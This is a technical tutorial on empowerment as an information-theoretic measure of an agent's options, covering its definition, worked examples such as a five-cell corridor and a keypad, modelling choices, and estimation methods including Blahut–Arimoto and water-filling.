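# Empowerment as a measure of options: how to define, calculate and judge it

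## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, the largest influence an agent's next few actions could have on a later observation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose score for the situations an animal or a robot might be in. Ji, Levine and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), mention assistance as one of its recent uses, where an AI system's objective is the empowerment of the person it helps. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), treat empowerment as a candidate measure of power. Such a measure would help people recognise an AI system that is amassing power and track how much power they themselves keep as AI systems spread.

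### Actions as messages

An *agent* is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a program in a simulated world. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including everything around the agent that affects what can happen next. At each step, the agent takes one available *action*, the state changes, and a sensor returns an *observation*. The observation may reveal the whole state or only part of it, such as the agent's position. An *environment model* gives the probability of each observation for a given starting state and set of actions, taken in order.

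Klyubin and his colleagues treated this arrangement as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the input, an observation is the output, and the world distorts the signal to some degree in between. The agent's control can then be measured by how much someone who sees the output could learn about the input. Shannon had already developed the mathematics for this in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), with telegraphs and telephones in mind.

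Shannon measured information in bits. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits because together they have 2^N positions. A choice among M equally likely possibilities is therefore log₂ M bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Shannon deliberately left out meaning, because the engineer's equipment has to work for any message in the set of possible messages. Likewise, the empowerment calculation does not depend on whether an outcome is pleasant or useful.

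When the possibilities are not equally likely, *entropy* takes the place of the plain logarithm. For a random quantity X it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x),$$

the average uncertainty about X before anyone looks. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0. *Conditional entropy*, written H(O | A), is the uncertainty about O that remains on average for someone who knows A. *Mutual information* is the drop from one to the other:

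$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A).$$

Subtracting H(O | A) from H(O) leaves out variety that the agent does not control. Suppose an agent presses buttons while a screen shows one of a hundred equally likely pictures, whichever button it presses. H(O) is 6.64 bits. Knowing which button the agent pressed does not reduce that uncertainty, so H(O | A) is also 6.64 bits and the mutual information is zero.

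A *channel* is a table of probabilities p(o | a), one row per input, showing how likely each output is. Mutual information depends on the table and also on how often the sender uses each input. *Channel capacity* depends on the table alone, because it takes the best case over all input probabilities:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O).$$

Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols. Each symbol carries five bits, so a teletype that can send n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second, even when the operator types slowly or stops typing.

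For empowerment, the table has to be causal. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), defines each entry as the probability of an observation when someone intervenes to set the action. How often actions and observations occur together is not enough. If a person carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, carrying it is strongly correlated with rain but has no influence on the weather.

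### The definition

For a state s and a horizon of k steps, empowerment is

$$E_k(s) = \max_{p(a^k)} I(A^k;\, O_{t+k} \mid s).$$

Here t is the present moment. A^k is the sequence of the next k actions, from A_t to A_{t+k−1}, treated as a single input, and a^k is any particular sequence. O_{t+k} is the observation after the last action. The bar followed by s means the agent starts in state s. p(a^k) assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and the maximum runs over all such assignments. The result lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of possible sequences or the number of possible observations, whichever number is smaller. Klyubin and colleagues write n for the horizon k and S for the sensor reading, and other papers use T or H for the horizon. In this basic version the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance. Versions that let it react along the way, or that use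 a different sensor, can give different numbers.

The original 2005 formula did not include the state *s*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, worked out the state-specific form, which can give a very different result. For example, a light switch might be wired in reverse in half of all rooms. Across all rooms, "up" and "down" each light the lamp half of the time, so the capacity is zero. In any one room, the switch controls the lamp completely, so the capacity is one bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer on measures of this kind, explains that conditioning on the state is needed in practice because an agent that chooses its actions by empowerment has to distinguish between states of its environment.

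### Five cells in a row

For example, an agent moves in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it can go left, stay or go right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it was. The horizon k is 2, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 action sequences. The observation is the agent's position after the second step.

Nothing in the corridor is random, so anyone who knows the action sequence knows the final cell. H(O | A^k) is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final position, which is greatest when every reachable cell is equally likely. Salge and colleagues derive the general rule that in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. From cell 3 the agent can reach all five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From cell 1 it can reach only cells 1, 2 and 3, which gives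 log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. From cell 2 it can reach four cells, which gives 2 bits.

The reason for maximising over input probabilities appears when the agent in cell 3 picks among the nine sequences at random.

| Final cell | Sequences that lead there from cell 3 | Probability if all nine are equally likely | Probability at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left-left | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| 2 | left-stay, stay-left | 2/9 | 1/5 |
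| 3 | left-right, right-left, stay-stay | 3/9 | 1/5 |
| 4 | right-stay, stay-right | 2/9 | 1/5 |
| 5 | right-right | 1/9 | 1/5 |

When the nine sequences are equally likely, the entropy of the final position is 2.20 bits, about 0.12 below the capacity. It falls short because three sequences lead back to the middle and only one leads to each end, so the final positions are not equally likely. These unequal probabilities don't affect which cells the agent can reach. The gap is wider from cell 1, where five of the nine sequences end at the wall and a uniform choice of sequence gives 1.35 bits against a capacity of 1.58.

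### What the maximising probabilities are for

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising behaviour, shown by the fifths in the last column, "a device for scoring the state", and they separate it from any model of what a person will do. The corridor gives a reason to agree with them, because several behaviours reach the same maximum. The fifth that belongs to cell 3 can go to stay-stay, left-right, right-left or any mixture of these, and the score is still 2.32 bits.

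Klyubin and colleagues remarked in 2005 that an agent should follow the maximising distribution, here the fifths, if it wants to inject as much information as possible into its own sensor. That is an unusual goal, and the distribution is not advice for agents with other goals. An agent that seeks high empowerment, for example, would walk to cell 3 of the corridor and stay there.

An agent in cell 3 thus has an empowerment of 2.32 bits whether it never moves or always sets off to the right. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* likewise describes empowerment as depending on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts.

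Ji and colleagues call the capacity potential empowerment, and they call the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries into the future effective empowerment. They give the example of a hiker on a mountain peak with trails leading down on every side. The hiker's potential empowerment is high even while sitting still, but effective empowerment requires going down by different trails on different occasions. An agent that always turns right has no effective empowerment, because an action that was certain beforehand conveys no information. Effective empowerment can equal the capacity but never exceed it, so a record of what someone did can set a lower bound on their potential empowerment. A record of monotonous behaviour does not show whether they lacked options or did not want to use them.

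In a noisy world, counting outcomes is not enough, and the bits are harder to picture. A lever with two positions that produces the opposite result 11 per cent of the time has a capacity of 0.50 bits. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, capacity describes coding over repeated uses. Over a long run of pulls, each from the same starting state, a sender with a good code could send about one reliable yes-or-no for every two pulls. This does not mean the lever works half of the time, since a lever that did would have a capacity of zero. For someone who will pull the lever once and needs the right result, the 89 per cent chance of getting it is more useful than the capacity.

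### A utility function without a task

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv set out to address a problem with utility functions, the formulas that specify which situations an artificial system should prefer. Designers have to build a new one for each task and then keep adjusting it. Organisms partly solve this problem through homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature or blood sugar within bounds, but the variables differ from species to species. The researchers wanted a measure that was *local*, requiring no long history or knowledge of the whole world, and *universal*, taking the same form for any body in any surroundings. *Empowerment*, their second paper of that year, adds an evolutionary motive. Populations are finite and often small, and death alone seems to give them too little feedback to shape behaviour for every situation. A score that reflected the animal's present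 position could supply the missing feedback.

Empowerment was meant to unify quantities such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. More of each means that the bacterium, chimpanzee or person could do more. The board game Othello offered a precedent in which options are easier to count. Strategy improved when players discovered *mobility*, the number of moves open to a player in a position. The winner is whoever has more discs at the end, so mobility is only a proxy, but everything else being equal, a player does well to seek more of it.

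Counting moves does not carry over directly to animals and robots, because different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results. In the corridor, the agent has nine sequences in cell 1 and nine in cell 3, so mobility cannot distinguish the end from the middle. Capacity can, because it counts only the differences between actions that show up in the observation. Klyubin and colleagues give the two simplest cases: an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same has no control (0 bits), and an agent that can reliably bring about two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from (1 bit).

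Salge and colleagues sum up the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They recommend pursuing status, money and control to someone who does not know what else to do, which makes the rule a default for the undecided. They ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and expect most people to say yes even with no bottle to open. The condition "everything else being equal" matters here, because a corkscrew costs money and takes up room in a drawer, and the formula includes neither. They also acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that happens to lie in a state with low empowerment, and they consider the evidence for the underlying hypotheses, about evolution and about useful behaviour in machines, inconclusive.

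The second paper of 2005 describes a case in which an agent's options can increase without any benefit to the agent. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with eyes that lives in complete darkness, and they assume that running a sensor uses resources. The eyes can't detect any effect of the agent's actions, so they add nothing to its empowerment, and an evolutionary process that selects for empowerment will tend to remove them. If the agent can produce a flash that its eyes can see, the flash and the eyes together form a working channel, and the same process keeps both, whether or not the flash is useful "in the common sense of the word".

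Suppose the agent in the corridor has a lamp that it can leave on or off at the last step without giving up a move, and the observation includes the lamp. Each final position can then occur with the lamp on or off, so empowerment rises by exactly one bit everywhere, to 3.32 bits in the middle and 2.58 at either end. An agent at the end wall with a lamp that serves no purpose therefore scores higher than an agent in the middle without one (2.32 bits), although it can reach two fewer cells.

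## Choosing the actions, horizon, observations and environment model

The lamp added one bit to every score in the corridor because the observation included it, and would have added nothing if the observation had covered only position. Calculating empowerment requires four such choices: which actions the agent may take, how many steps it gets, what is observed afterwards, and which probabilities connect the actions to the observation. These choices can change a value from zero to its maximum or reverse the order of two states, so a figure in bits can't be interpreted unless its author states all four.

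### Actions

The broadest option is to allow every sequence of k available actions. This requires no assumptions about what the agent knows or has the resources to do, and two agents with the same body in the same place get the same score. It also gives the right answer in the simplest test case, a system whose state keeps changing although only one action exists. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, calculated the empowerment of such a system as 0 bits at one, two and three steps, which is correct because an agent without alternatives cannot steer the system.

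A keypad shows where the widest choice goes wrong. One four-digit code in 10,000 opens a door, a person may enter one code, and the observation is whether the door is open. The code fully determines the result and there are two possible results, so the capacity is 1 bit. To reach it, the person would have to enter the right code half of the time and a wrong one the other half. Someone who has no idea of the code can only guess. With all codes equally likely, the mutual information is

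$$-\tfrac{1}{10000}\log_2\tfrac{1}{10000}-\tfrac{9999}{10000}\log_2\tfrac{9999}{10000}\approx 0.0015 \text{ bits},$$

nearly 700 times less than the capacity. The owner of the house and a burglar both have an empowerment of 1 bit.

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes the same problem on a larger scale. Some bit sequences of reasonable length would give a person billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if they sent them to the internet now. If every sequence counts, that money is as accessible as the money in the person's own bank account, even though nobody could feasibly compute the right sequence. Cannell suggests counting only the states that the agent is likely to be able to reach, and treating its future actions as the output of a physical computer with limited resources, but offers no formula for this. Counting every sequence also wrongly assumes that the agent can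 always send any sequence, which means that nobody can unplug it.

Costs are easier to write down. Tsiokos defines *feasible empowerment*, which gives each action a cost c(a) and the agent a starting budget r(s). A sequence counts only if the agent can pay for all of it,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} c(a_{t+i}) \le r(s),$$

and feasible empowerment is the capacity of the channel that remains. In the corridor, suppose that a step left or right costs 1, staying costs nothing, and the agent has a budget of 1. From cell 3 it can then end in cell 2, 3 or 4, and its two-step empowerment falls from 2.32 to 1.58 bits. At the end wall the value falls from 1.58 to 1 bit. Tsiokos checks the budget only once, at the start, and acknowledges that this can overstate or understate the agent's options if its resources change along the way.

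In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv limit the number of sequences instead, because they think it very unlikely that organisms search through all of them. In one of their grid worlds, 64 three-step sequences lead to only 16 end positions, so an agent can keep one sequence for each position without losing any empowerment. If it can keep only 12 sequences, it gives up four positions and its empowerment falls from 4 to 3.58 bits. The method drops positions that many sequences reach in favour of those that few reach.

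Limiting the number of presses or the size of the memory does not help with the keypad, however. Every code takes four presses, so no limit on presses can exclude only the right one. A memory with room for two codes, chosen to keep as many bits as possible, would hold the right code and a wrong one, which again gives 1 bit. The burglar doesn't know which code is right, and the environment model is the place to represent that.

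### Horizon

A longer horizon takes in consequences that need time to develop. It also changes the scale. With |A| actions available at each step there are |A|^k sequences, and their number limits empowerment:

$$E_k(s) \le k \log_2 |A|.$$

This limit grows with every step, which makes 3 bits at k = 2 a different result from 3 bits at k = 20. The values themselves often stop growing much earlier, as they do in the corridor:

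| Horizon k | End (cell 1) | Cell 2 | Centre (cell 3) | Upper limit, k log₂ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 6.34 |

With one step, the centre scores no higher than the cell beside it. With four steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so every position gets the same score. Only k = 2 gives all three positions different scores.

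Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze of ten by ten cells, where the agent can move in four directions or stay. At k = 5 the scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells), while the limit is 11.6 bits. With a single step, an agent in a tiny room would score as high as one in an open field, as long as no wall is directly beside it. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so the score would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits throughout the maze.

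The horizon can also change which of two positions scores higher. Suppose an agent with the same five actions stands at a crossing with four dead-end arms, each one cell long. It can reach five cells, so it scores 2.32 bits at every horizon. Another agent stands at the end of a corridor of 50 cells. With one step it can reach only two cells (1 bit). With four steps it can reach five and ties with the first agent, and with more steps it scores higher, reaching 21 cells (4.39 bits) at 20 steps.

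Tsiokos gives an example in which one step is too few to show any difference between two versions of an environment. An agent moves left or right around a ring, and in one version the effect of a move depends on a phase that changes over time. Noise, costs and budgets are the same in both. At k = 1 the median feasible empowerment is 1.05 bits in both versions. At k = 2 it is 1.66 bits with the phase and 1.12 without, because the phase makes the order of the moves matter. By k = 5 the value without the phase has fallen to 1.07 bits, although the upper limit is two and a half times as high as at k = 2. One likely reason is that more noise builds up over a longer fixed sequence and blurs the result.

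A short horizon misses whatever lies beyond it, while a long one can make every state look alike and requires the environment model to be right over more steps. The horizon should depend on the question. For example, if the question is whether a person can leave a burning room, k should cover a minute or two. If the question does not determine the horizon, a ranking that holds at several horizons is more trustworthy than one calculated at a single k.

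### Observations

The original definition uses the agent's own sensors, so an effect counts only if the agent can perceive it. This suits an agent that must choose its moves from what it senses, but it makes the score depend on how finely the sensor distinguishes outcomes. Suppose the corridor agent's sensor reports only "centre" or "not centre". With two steps, an agent in cell 3 can stay or leave, and an agent in cell 1 can reach the centre or not. Both now score 1 bit, so their scores no longer differ, even though only the sensor has changed.

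Klyubin and colleagues tested this with a box in the middle of an open grid, again with five actions and k = 5. When the agent can push the box but not sense it, the score is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. When the agent can also sense the box, scores rise near it, because routes that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. Salge and colleagues stress that sensing the box lets the agent tell more states of the world apart, though its actions produce no more of them than before. A box that the agent cannot push lowers the scores around it because it stands in the way, whether or not the agent can sense it.

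A more serious weakness of using the agent's own sensors is that the information from actions to sensors can rise while the agent's influence on the rest of the world stays the same. Cannell gives two examples. The first is an echo command in a text world. If an agent types ten characters from a set of 64 and the computer prints them back, the agent's observation reveals everything it typed, so the capacity is the full 60 bits. A switch that starts or stops a power station would give it 1 bit. The second example is a mirror. An agent with a camera but no view of its own body may get the same picture whichever way it holds its arms, but in front of a mirror, every pose produces a different picture.

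Cannell proposes measuring the information from actions to the future *state* of the world instead of to the sensor reading. This helps because the sensor reading is then only a small part of what is measured. But someone still has to decide which variables belong to the state. If the text on the screen is one of them, the measure still includes the 60 bits. The full state also includes effects that the agent will never notice, such as the position of a box it can push but not sense. Including these effects is a drawback if the agent uses its own score to choose actions, but an advantage if an outsider wants to know how much the agent could change.

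A wider choice still is the whole *trajectory*, the series of states from the first step to the last. It credits the agent with the route as well as the destination. In the corridor with k = 2, the choice of observation gives these values:

| Observation | End (cell 1) | Centre (cell 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre or not, after the last step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position after the last step | 1.58 | 2.32 |
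| Position after every step | 2.32 | 3.17 |

Observing the trajectory can separate states that score the same when only the final position is observed. At k = 4, where the corridor scores were all 2.32 bits, the end has 35 possible trajectories and the centre has 69, which gives 5.13 and 6.11 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that a sensor recording every past action makes all action sequences distinguishable, so every state scores the maximum of k log₂|A|, even if the actions have no other effect. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-knowing, all-powerful agent finds no state better than any other.

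### Environment model

The channel's probabilities must be causal, as the umbrella example showed. An experimenter can find them by forcing each action in turn and recording the results. Records of ordinary behaviour are enough only if the observation does not influence the action and nothing else influences both.

Tsiokos illustrates the error with what he calls the schedule trap. An external schedule, such as a timer, determines the next state, and the agent's actions have no effect. In the correct model, all rows of the channel are identical, so empowerment is 0 bits. A modeller who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action gets 1 bit, the highest possible value for two outcomes.

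Empowerment also depends on where the modeller draws the line between agent and environment. In another of Tsiokos's ring worlds, the agent has a skill level, and its moves go astray less often when it is more skilled. The list of actions stays the same, but the median two-step empowerment rises from 0.73 bits at the lowest of three skill levels to 1.34 bits at the highest. A model that assumes perfect execution would give the least and most skilled agents the same score.

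Empowerment also depends on whose probabilities we use. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, write p for the probabilities in the physical world and q for those in the agent's internal model. Their agent calculates its empowerment from q, which it updates with experience, so the value can change even when the world doesn't. The burglar at the keypad initially gives every code the same chance of opening the door, one in 10,000, so the rows of the channel are identical and empowerment is 0 bits. Learning the first three digits leaves ten candidates and raises empowerment to 0.055 bits. Learning the last digit raises it to 1 bit, which is the value under the true dynamics throughout.

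Salge and colleagues, crediting Capdepuy, give the general rule that an agent that does not know which state it is in has empowerment no higher than the average it would have if it knew, and that partial knowledge puts it somewhere in between. The rule assumes that the agent's information is incomplete but correct. False beliefs can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, someone who believes that a disconnected switch controls the lamp has 1 bit under q and 0 under p. The right model for predicting what an empowerment-seeking agent will do is q, because the agent acts on it. Measuring what a person can bring about requires the true dynamics and an accurate account of what the person knows.

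Other people and machines are part of the environment too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average their behaviour into the channel. If b is the other agent's action and π(b | s) is the probability that it takes this action in state s, the channel for one step is

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where P gives the probability of the next state s′ when both actions are known. Suppose a person can push a door or leave it alone, and a housemate may have bolted it from the other side. If the housemate never bolts the door, the person has 1 bit. If the housemate always does, the person has none. If the housemate tosses a coin and the person cannot see the bolt, a push works half of the time and the capacity is 0.32 bits. A person who could see the bolt first would have 1 bit on half of the occasions and none on the others, an average of 0.5. The door and the person are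 the same in every case, so the value depends on what someone else decides to do, which matters when bits stand in for freedom.

### Deciding in advance or along the way

So far, the agent has chosen its whole sequence of actions before the first step. This *open-loop* form simplifies the calculation, because each sequence can be treated as a single action. In the *closed-loop* form, each action may depend on what the agent has observed up to that point.

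Suppose one of two buttons produces outcome A and the other produces outcome B, and a light comes on at random, left or right, to show which button produces A. A person who must choose a button before the light comes on gets A half the time with either button, so the open-loop capacity from button to outcome is 0 bits. A person who sees the light first can choose either outcome, so the capacity is 1 bit.

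The usual formula does not find that bit. Suppose the person looks at the light and aims for A on half of the occasions and for B on the other half. Each button then leads to each outcome equally often, so the mutual information between button and outcome is zero, although the person controls the outcome completely. The control becomes visible only to someone who also takes the light into account. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, does this at every step:

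$$I(A^k \to O^k \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} I(A^i;\, O_i \mid O^{i-1}, s).$$

Here steps are counted from the present. A^i stands for the first i actions, O_i for the observation after the i-th action, and O^{i−1} for all observations before it. Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations revealed. In the example, the first term is 0, since the person has no influence on the light, and the second is 1 bit.

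Directed information also excludes the influence of observations on actions. Suppose the buttons are disconnected and the person presses whichever one the light indicates. The actions and observations have 1 bit of mutual information because the light determines the action, but the directed information from the actions to the observations is 0.

Capdepuy proposed using directed information for empowerment, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts it as the more general starting point. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) developed a version that allows for feedback, called *process empowerment*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly maximize the directed information from a person's actions to the whole trajectory, over all rules by which the person could react to what has happened so far. This maximum is at least the open-loop value for the final state, because the rules include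 fixed action sequences and the trajectory includes the final state. It cannot exceed k log₂|A|.

In the example of the light, this generous measure gives 1 bit both to the person who looks and to a person in a blindfold, who cannot control whether the outcome is A or B. The blindfolded person's action still leaves a full bit in the trajectory, because anyone who later sees both the light and the outcome can work out which button that person pressed. To measure control of the outcome, one can take the outcome alone as the observation and whole plans as the inputs, such as "press the button that the light indicates" and "press the other one". The person who looks then has 1 bit and the person in the blindfold has 0.

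Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but to make the calculation much harder. It makes no difference in a deterministic world that the agent knows, because the agent can predict everything it would see. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), found a large difference in a grid world with random events. If an agent in the open centre follows a fixed sequence of actions, its risk of being sent back grows rapidly with the number of steps. Open-loop empowerment therefore falls as sequences get longer, and is highest in a corridor in one corner. Closed-loop empowerment keeps rising with the number of steps and is highest in the centre. An agent that maximised open-loop empowerment would leave the centre for the corridor, even though it has more options in the centre when it can respond to what it sees.

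Their conclusion that nobody should use open-loop policies even to measure empowerment goes too far for someone who must commit in advance, for example by posting a letter of instructions. But for a person who can watch and adjust, the open-loop value may be far too low. In the grid world, the error is large enough to reverse a ranking.

### What to state with a value

Tsiokos limits the claims in the ring worlds to comparisons in which the output and the horizon match, and the same discipline suits any use of empowerment. Anyone who reports a value should state:

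- which actions and sequences count, what they cost, and whether later actions may depend on what the agent sees on the way;
- the horizon k, how long a step lasts, and whether the figure is for the whole horizon or per step;
- which variables the observation includes, and whether it covers the final moment or the whole trajectory;
- the starting state, where the probabilities come from, what the agent knows, and how everyone else is assumed to behave.

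For the corridor, a complete statement would be: "Empowerment from cell 3 is 2.32 bits for the whole horizon of k = 2. The agent can choose any of the nine fixed sequences of left, stay and right, and the observation is its final position. Moves never fail, the agent knows where it is, and nobody else is in the corridor."

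## Calculating or estimating the value

Once someone has chosen the actions, horizon, observation and environment model, they still have to find the maximum in the definition. For the corridor, this takes a minute by hand. For a web browser or a robot arm, an exact calculation is usually impossible, so a published value is an estimate. The right method depends mainly on whether the environment is noisy and whether the table of probabilities is small enough to write down.

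| Situation | Method | Required input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic and discrete | Count the distinguishable outcomes | A list of transitions or a simulator | The exact value |
| Noisy, with a small table | Blahut–Arimoto algorithm | The probability of every observation for every action sequence | A range that contains the exact value and can be made as narrow as needed |
| Continuous, with a known model | Linearisation and water-filling | The model, the noise level and a limit on the strength of the actions | The exact value for a simplified channel |
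| Large or unknown | Variational or contrastive estimation | Many examples of actions and their outcomes | A lower bound, or an estimate without a guarantee |

### Deterministic worlds

In a deterministic world such as the corridor, k-step empowerment is log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can bring about with k actions. An algorithm can count these without trying every action sequence. It starts with a set that contains only the current state. In each round, it applies every action to every state in the set, and the distinct results form the next set. After k rounds, it converts the states into observations and counts the distinct ones. In the corridor, the set grows from {3} to {2, 3, 4} and then to all five cells, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

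Removing duplicates greatly reduces the computation. In a maze of 100 cells with five actions, each round needs at most 500 transitions, so a horizon of 100 steps needs at most 50,000, compared with 5¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences. This works when the observation depends only on the final state. If the observation is the whole trajectory, two routes to the same cell count as different outcomes and must stay separate.

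Trying a random sample of sequences instead underestimates the value whenever the sample misses an outcome. With the keypad, a sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 codes has a 90 per cent chance of missing the right one, and the result is then 0 bits instead of 1. In a noisy world, counting outcomes overestimates the value, because it treats outcomes that depend partly on chance as if the agent fully controlled them.

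### Small noisy worlds

Suppose a stiff door opens half the time when a person pushes it and never opens when the person waits. It has the same table of probabilities as the door that a housemate bolts on the toss of a coin, so its capacity is also 0.32 bits. This is less than the 1 bit given by counting the two outcomes, open and closed, because the person could have either pushed or waited when the door stays closed. If the person is equally likely to push or wait, the door opens a quarter of the time and the entropy of the outcome is 0.811 bits. Knowing the action leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.311 bits.

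The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, finds the action probabilities that maximise this number. Its input is the channel table p(o | a), in which a stands for a whole action sequence. The probabilities p(a) can start out equal, and the algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how often each observation occurs overall, p(o) = Σₐ p(a) p(o | a).
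2. For each action sequence, calculate how much its outcomes differ from that overall pattern:

$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)}.$$

3. Shift probability towards the sequences whose outcomes differ most:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,2^{d(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\,2^{d(a)}.$$

The average of d(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information under the current probabilities. The same quantities also give a lower and an upper limit for the capacity C:

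$$\log_2 Z \;\le\; C \;\le\; \max_a d(a).$$

For the door, the calculation runs as follows:

| Updates so far | P(push) | d(push) | d(wait) | Mutual information | Limits for the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 | 0.315 to 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 | 0.319 to 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0.321 to 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.322 | 0.322 to 0.323 |

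The probabilities approach P(push) = 0.4, where both actions have the same d and the capacity is log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.322 bits. Pushing gets less than half the probability because a failed push looks just like waiting.

Salge and colleagues suggest stopping when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, the calculation for the door would stop after one update, although the upper limit is still 0.06 bits above the estimate. It is safer to stop when the gap between the limits is small enough, because the remaining error can be no larger than that gap. Salge and colleagues also warn that no starting probability may be zero, because each update multiplies the old probability and a zero would stay zero.

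Each update goes through the whole table, which has |A|^k rows and one column for each observation. Merging identical rows first saves time and does not change the capacity. Closed-loop plans, which specify an action for every series of observations, need far more rows. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 32 fixed five-step action sequences but about two billion five-step closed-loop plans.

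Skipping the maximisation and treating all sequences as equally likely can give a value far below the capacity. Jung (2011) gave an example in the talk *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. An agent has 101 actions, of which 100 lead to one outcome and the last to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only 0.055 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit, because the maximisation gives half of the probability to the last action and divides the other half among the remaining hundred.

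The error from assuming that all action sequences are equally likely can also grow with the horizon. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) calculated the capacity, and the mutual information with equal probabilities, for a small world with an inescapable state. From one of the other states, the agent's two actions lead to different outcomes, and the capacity is 1 bit at every horizon from one to five steps. With equal probabilities, the mutual information falls from 1 bit at one step to 0.19 bits at five, because most of the 32 five-step action sequences end in the inescapable state. Someone who used equal probabilities could conclude that the agent loses most of its options over time, although it can still choose between two outcomes.

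If the table comes from experiments, chance differences between its rows can look like influence. Suppose 100 buttons have no effect on a door that is open half of the time, and an experimenter presses each button ten times. There is a 43 per cent chance that the door is open at least nine times for one button and at most once for another. In that case, the capacity of the recorded table is at least 0.53 bits, although the true value is zero. Maximisation increases the error by concentrating on the rows that look most different. More trials per row reduce the error, and so does merging buttons that should be equivalent.

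### Continuous systems

Positions, speeds and forces can take infinitely many values, so the definition fails without noise. If the slightest difference in force led to a distinguishable position, an agent could send unlimited information with one push. Jung and colleagues point out that even with a finite list of actions, each action in a noiseless continuous system normally has its own outcome, so every state has the maximum value. They add a little random noise, which can represent the limited precision of a sensor or motor.

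The effect of noise is easiest to see when the outcome is the action multiplied by a strength g, plus random noise with variance σ². If the average square of the action cannot exceed P, called the power limit, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2 P}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With g and P both equal to 1, the capacity is 0.5 bits at a noise variance of 1, 3.33 bits at 0.01 and 6.64 bits at 0.0001. It grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, or if there is no power limit. A value for a continuous system therefore has to come with both the noise variance and the power limit.

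Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use a method that extends this formula to many actions and several observed quantities:

1. Simulate the system without any control for the length of the horizon.
2. Calculate how much each observed quantity would change if each action changed slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix G.
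3. Assume that the actions follow a normal distribution with a limited total power, and add normally distributed noise to the observation.
4. Find the best way to divide the power.

In the last step, a standard matrix decomposition turns G into separate channels with strengths g₁, g₂ and so on. If they all have the same noise variance σ², the best division of power is

$$P_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{g_i^2}\right),$$

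where the level μ makes the powers add up to the limit. The method is called *water-filling* because it resembles pouring water into a container with an uneven floor. The deepest part, which is the channel with the least noise relative to its strength, fills first.

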